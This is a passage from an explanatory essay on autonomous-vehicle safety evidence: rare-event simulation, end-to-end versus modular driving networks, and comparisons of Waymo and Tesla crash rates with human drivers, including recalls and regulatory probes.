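Simulation can also shorten testing by making rare events happen more often and then giving them less weight in the results. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out without looking at one crossing in a million. A simulator can make this happen at one crossing in 100, 10,000 times the real rate, and count each resulting crash as 1/10,000 of a crash. If 50 of a million simulated crossings end in such a crash, the estimate is 0.005 crashes per million crossings, or one in 200 million. Ordinary simulation would need about 200 million crossings to produce one such crash.

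*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) applies this idea to whole driving systems. It estimates how often, in normal traffic, the time left before a collision falls below a safe limit. The paper argues that trying to prove a car "correct" is hopeless because nobody can define correct behaviour for every case. For example, a car might run a red light to avoid being hit from behind by a lorry, and whether that is right depends on who is in the junction.

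The estimated crash rate depends on the simulator's assumptions. If pedestrians really step out ten times as often as the engineers assume, the real crash rate is ten times the estimate. Liu and Feng add that the corrections become unreliable when many road users are involved, so most such tests cover short scenes with few road users. Their method, dense deep reinforcement learning, trains the surrounding cars in a simulator to create dangerous situations and learns only from the critical moments. They report that it greatly reduces the noise, but they describe the general problem as unsolved.

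### Matching human drivers

A self-driving car doesn't have to be perfect to be worth using, because human drivers aren't perfect either. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal US crashes and distraction in 10%, and a computer is never drunk or distracted. A driving system could therefore have a few strange weaknesses, as KataGo does, and still kill fewer people than human drivers.

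This is a good reply to anyone who demands worst-case skill from a car, but it doesn't make the evidence easier to collect. A fleet still needs the 273 million miles to show that it is no worse than the average driver, and more to show that it is much safer. Some commentators want self-driving cars to be up to 100 times as safe as people. Showing that a fleet is 100 times as safe would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

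Liu and Feng point out that people learn to drive with less than 100 hours of practice, and hardly any of them meet a child running into the road in that time. Learners cope with rare dangers because they already know what children, ice and lorries do. Liu and Feng therefore consider models pretrained on large amounts of text and images a promising way to address the curse of rarity, although these models still sometimes produce false information.

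## End-to-end driving on public roads

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in a growing number of US cities. It reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. In 2020, Tampuu and colleagues expected an end-to-end approach to drive cars through cities in the near future. Waymo's cars now drive themselves through cities, but the company rejects end-to-end driving in the strict sense, so its mileage alone doesn't settle whether that prediction came true.

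### From lane keeping to city streets

ALVINN, the small network that steered a vehicle on public roads in 1989, received camera and radar images. A later project, DAVE, taught a small robot car with two cameras to avoid obstacles in a cluttered backyard.

In 2016 the chip company NVIDIA trained a much larger convolutional network to steer an ordinary car on motorways and residential streets. It learned from about 72 hours of human driving. NVIDIA counted six seconds of human driving for each time the safety driver had to take over:

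autonomy = 1 − (number of takeovers × 6 seconds) / total time

On a drive in New Jersey, the car was rated about 98% autonomous, with each human takeover counted as six seconds of non-autonomous driving. This amounts to one takeover every five minutes, excluding those for lane changes and turns from one road to another. The experiment showed that a network can learn to follow a road from images, but the car was nowhere near driving unattended.

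Wayve's 2019 lane-following experiment differs from this line of work because it applied deep reinforcement learning, the method used in games, to a real car. The car trained entirely on the road, without a simulator. This was feasible on a quiet lane, where a safety driver could catch every mistake. In a city, a network that starts by steering at random would endanger people. The distance it covers before the driver steps in is also a poor measure of whether it gives way correctly.

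Wayve's city network of 2020 learned from recordings of human drivers, who mostly drive straight ahead at a steady speed. A network trained on such recordings can score well even if it handles turns poorly. Wayve therefore sorted the examples into bins by steering angle and gave each example a weight equal to the width of its bin divided by the number of examples in it. If 9,000 examples fall in a bin one degree wide and ten fall in a bin 20 degrees wide, the weights are 1/9,000 and 2, so each sharp-turn example counts 18,000 times as much as each nearly straight one. Wayve applied the same weighting to speed within each bin and found that it needed no artificial training images. The weighting only helps with situations that are in the recordings.

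### What Waymo's cars learn

Waymo at first used many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to recognise green lights, but has gradually merged them into fewer, larger ones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the resulting large network, which has two parts that interpret the surroundings. The fast part combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) quickly enough to handle sudden events. The slow part is a vision-language model, pretrained on images and text, which Waymo built with Google's Gemini and trained further on driving. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the next lane is free, the fast part finds a clear path, but the slow part can prompt the car to turn round.

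A third part takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. Waymo trains the parts together, so training on errors in the path also adjusts the parts that interpret the scene, and the parts can pass on information that no engineer specified. But the network also produces lists of objects and road features, and the cars carry detailed maps. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. Waymo's system is therefore end-to-end in the loose sense of the 2020 survey, because neural networks make the main driving decisions, but not in the strict sense, which excludes hand-written parts.

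Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers for training, but its driverless cars have now recorded far more driving. A program called the Critic flags poor driving in these recordings, and Waymo uses improved versions of the same moments as training examples. Waymo also trains the network by reinforcement learning in a simulator where other road users react to it, and the Critic helps supply the rewards. Waymo (2026) reports billions of simulated miles, including encounters with cars driving the wrong way.

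Waymo uses trial and error, as the game systems did, but adds it to a network that has already learned from recorded driving. DeepMind trained AlphaStar in the same order, starting with recorded human games. Waymo's full network is too large to run in a car, so a smaller one learns to reproduce its decisions.

### Tesla, Wayve and others

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla uses only cameras and a single network that turns images into steering commands. It also lists Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi as end-to-end developers. Tesla brought this design to its customers' cars in early 2024, with a network trained on videos of human driving. The company publishes little about the network, and most of what outsiders know comes from its managers. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on AI, described a learned simulator where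 Tesla tests its network and where the network can also practise.

Tesla's customers must watch the road and be ready to take over when they use its driving software. Its robotaxis use a modified version of that software, and some have run without a safety monitor since January 2026. In September 2026 Tesla offered rides in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, and it had permission to run 314 driverless cars in Texas, according to Engadget's *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides*.

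Wayve still uses a single network that learns mainly from recorded driving. In 2025 it agreed to supply Nissan with driver-assistance software, with which a person remains responsible for the driving. The Chinese company Li Auto introduced a driver-assistance system in 2024 that pairs an end-to-end network, trained on the driving of selected owners, with a slower vision-language model, much like Waymo's division into fast and slow parts. Pony.ai, which runs driverless taxis in several large Chinese cities, relies more on reinforcement learning in its own simulator because it believes a network that only copies people can't become much better than they are.

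PlusAI, a developer of self-driving lorries, comes closest to the game method, and its *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* cites AlphaZero as the precedent. The company starts from more than 7 million miles of expert driving, then has simulated drivers, each with its own goal, practise with one another. To make conflicts common, its engineers may order 60% of the drivers to change lanes at once. They also added motorways and heavy lorries, which have to choose a lane long before a merge or an exit. A separate layer still rejects any path proposed by the network that would lead to a collision. PlusAI says that its system is moving beyond human ability, but its account contains no crash figures.

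### Two analyses of Waymo's crashes

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. It takes its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA, the US road safety agency, requires of companies that run self-driving vehicles. The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. Waymo raises the human rate of injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that people don't report, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The comparison includes all crashes, whoever was at fault.

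| Crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row amounts to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. It doesn't show how Waymo's death rate compares, because Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. Waymo's mileage is nonetheless close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it matches human drivers.

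The largest improvement was at junctions, where there were 15 injury crashes between vehicles, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. Rear-end collisions fell by only about half, from 169 to 88, and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car can avoid running into the one in front, but it has less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

An outside study reached a similar conclusion with different methods. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Companies must report even a scratch, while most people would not call the police about one, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Removing duplicates, incidents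 on private land and some others left 736 crashes from all companies. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of these, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent.

The judgement is subjective, but the IIHS researchers counted doubtful cases as reportable, which works against Waymo. They also did not adjust for crashes that people failed to report.

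The two analyses differ most in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there than its human benchmark, while the IIHS study reports 76% fewer injury crashes and 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. The human benchmarks are far apart, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for IIHS. In Phoenix, Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains the gap almost exactly, raising the IIHS benchmark from 1.33 to 1.96 (1.33 / 0.68), compared with Waymo's 1.95. In San Francisco, the same correction raises the IIHS benchmark only from 1.27 to 1.87. The rest of the gap is presumably because IIHS used the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo used the busier streets where its taxis work.

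Waymo's choice is fairer in principle, but it makes the result depend on how well its model describes those streets. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 in San Francisco is still 64% below the lower benchmark of 1.87.

The evidence in the IIHS study is also thin in places. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, about as many as human drivers would have had, although Waymo's later and larger data set has 86% fewer cyclist crashes with injuries. Nearly half the driverless cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. No one died in the 50 million miles, but human drivers in those areas would have had only about one fatal crash over that distance.

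These results apply only to Waymo. Other companies don't publish the miles they drive without a person at the wheel, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains.

### Faults that the averages hide

Waymo's cars have made mistakes that few human drivers make. In December 2025 the company recalled its cars for a software update because they sometimes slowed down or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then passed them. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. NHTSA opened another investigation in January, after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor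 injuries.

Waymo's cars also had trouble on freeways. One drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. Others drove into construction zones. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eleven incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision or injury. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips across the country. By the end of November it had recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice on the same day, once for driving in closed lanes and once for not staying stopped when police officers signalled them to.

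All the cars run the same software, so a software fault affects the whole fleet. The school bus problem also resembles the attempts to repair KataGo, where training on known failures helped with those but left others. The published crash rates don't cover freeways, and they don't count cars that pass a school bus without hitting anyone. In August 2026 Waymo gave a police officer's hand signals as an example of what its vision-language model helps the car understand.

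Even so, the reduction in injuries is large. A passenger is probably safer in a Waymo car than in an average taxi, although the car may still handle a roadblock badly enough to fail a driving test.

### Tesla's shorter record

In July 2026 Tesla announced more than 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The phrase doesn't specify what counts as notable. US drivers average one reported crash in about 526,000 miles, so about half would also cover 380,000 miles without one. By September Tesla put the total at one million miles, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

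*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 driverless Tesla crashes in NHTSA's records up to September, over nearly 2 million miles. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have about eight police-reported crashes in that distance. Tesla's 24 include minor bumps, however. If 22% were serious enough for a police report, as IIHS found for earlier years, there would be about five. The true share is probably higher, because NHTSA has required fewer reports of minor damage since June 2025. The figures are consistent with a car somewhat safer than human drivers or one much more dangerous, so they do not establish the title's claim.

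More importantly for the 2020 prediction, it also found that a person was steering the Tesla remotely in five crashes, three of them since January 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, describes a remote driver. Waymo also uses remote staff, who advise the car.

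Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla sent dozens of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or brake pedals, onto the streets of Austin on 3 September 2026, and that NHTSA is auditing how Tesla certified that they meet safety standards. The cars had eight crashes in their first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026), which does not give the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

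Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, used partly redacted federal records to identify three more fatal US crashes in which one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems was reportedly switched on. Drivers were supposed to be watching the road while using these systems. They may have prevented many other crashes, or failed to prevent these because they weren't paying attention, so the records can't be used to judge how well the software would drive alone.

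### The case for modules and checks

In 2016, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, argued that end-to-end training can need exponentially more examples than training a system's parts separately when the task demands extreme accuracy, as driving does.

An invented example shows how the gap can arise. Suppose a car must act in an unusual way only when four conditions hold at once, and each holds independently in 1% of moments. The combination occurs once in 100 million moments, so an end-to-end network that learns only from the driver's final action needs 100 billion moments to see 1,000 examples. A modular system can learn to recognise each condition separately, which takes about 100,000 moments to provide 1,000 examples of each, and an engineer writes the rule that combines them. Adding a fifth such condition would multiply the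 moments the end-to-end network needs by 100 but hardly change the number the modular system needs.

The example favors modules in one respect, since it assumes that somebody knows the four conditions. Developers of end-to-end systems reply, as Hu did, that nobody can list all such conditions. Elluswamy argues that driving consists of many small trade-offs, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or briefly use the empty oncoming lane. A person sees the answer at once, but it is very hard to write as a formula, and recordings of good drivers contain it. Elluswamy also objects, as the 2020 survey did, that a fixed list of objects loses information.

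Some of the dispute has since disappeared. A network that learns from labels for pedestrians and traffic lights while it learns to drive can gain much of the efficiency that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua wanted, without passing everything through a fixed list of categories. Waymo's joint training does roughly this. Its engineers now call their old collection of specialised models "modular spaghetti", a criticism similar to the one its rivals make of modules.

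What remains is whether something separate should check the network's decisions. Mobileye proposed such a check in 2017. It calculates the smallest safe distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the following car, u is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the following car's reaction time. During that time the following car may accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes at B at most. If both cars travel at 20 metres a second, ρ is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, then d is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. The check would reject any path that brings the car closer than that, however the network chose it. Mobileye has kept to this approach, and in 2024 it described its design as a compound system, in which several subsystems with different sensors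 and methods back one another up.

A separate check makes dangerous failures much rarer if it fails independently of the network, because the chances of failure multiply. If the network chooses a dangerous path once in 100,000 hours and the check misses one such path in 100, a dangerous path gets through once in 10 million hours. But a planner and a check that rely on the same perception will both miss a pedestrian whom the sensors didn't pick up. A check also can't enforce a rule unless it detects that the rule applies. Waymo's layer tests paths against traffic laws, but its cars still passed school buses and entered closed lanes.

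Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Thirumalai said that even the best models hallucinate, and a car can't start again after a wrong answer. Waymo has tried such systems, so its judgment is worth taking seriously, but it also stands to benefit from the standard it proposes, which a newer company would find hard to meet. Waymo's record doesn't show how much the checks, extra sensors and maps each contribute to safety, because all its cars have them.

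### Whether the games pointed the way

Part of the conclusion of Tampuu and colleagues' 2020 survey has come true. Networks now make the main driving decisions in cars without drivers, and Tesla's design is close to end-to-end in the strict sense. But the strong evidence of safety comes from Waymo, which added checks because it found strict end-to-end driving inadequate. Tampuu and colleagues also wrote that modular systems were "still far from complete autonomy", but that same year Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix with a system that was then largely modular.

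The survey's prediction has held up better than the reason it gave. ALVINN, NVIDIA's network and Wayve's city driving system all learned by copying people, an approach older than any of the game results. The companies that now train their networks by trial and error mostly do so after training them on recordings, and in simulators that took years to build. Features that driving shares with Go, such as the number of possible states, played no part in these developments.

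The games did contribute a method. Reinforcement learning in simulation has become a normal stage of training, and PlusAI says it took self-play from AlphaZero. The method arrived later than one might have expected from the survey, and it improved networks that could already drive.

Image recognition and text generation, also on the survey's list of successes, have been applied to driving more directly than the game-playing systems. Waymo's cars use a model derived from a language model to interpret unusual scenes, but nothing derived from AlphaGo or OpenAI Five runs in any car.
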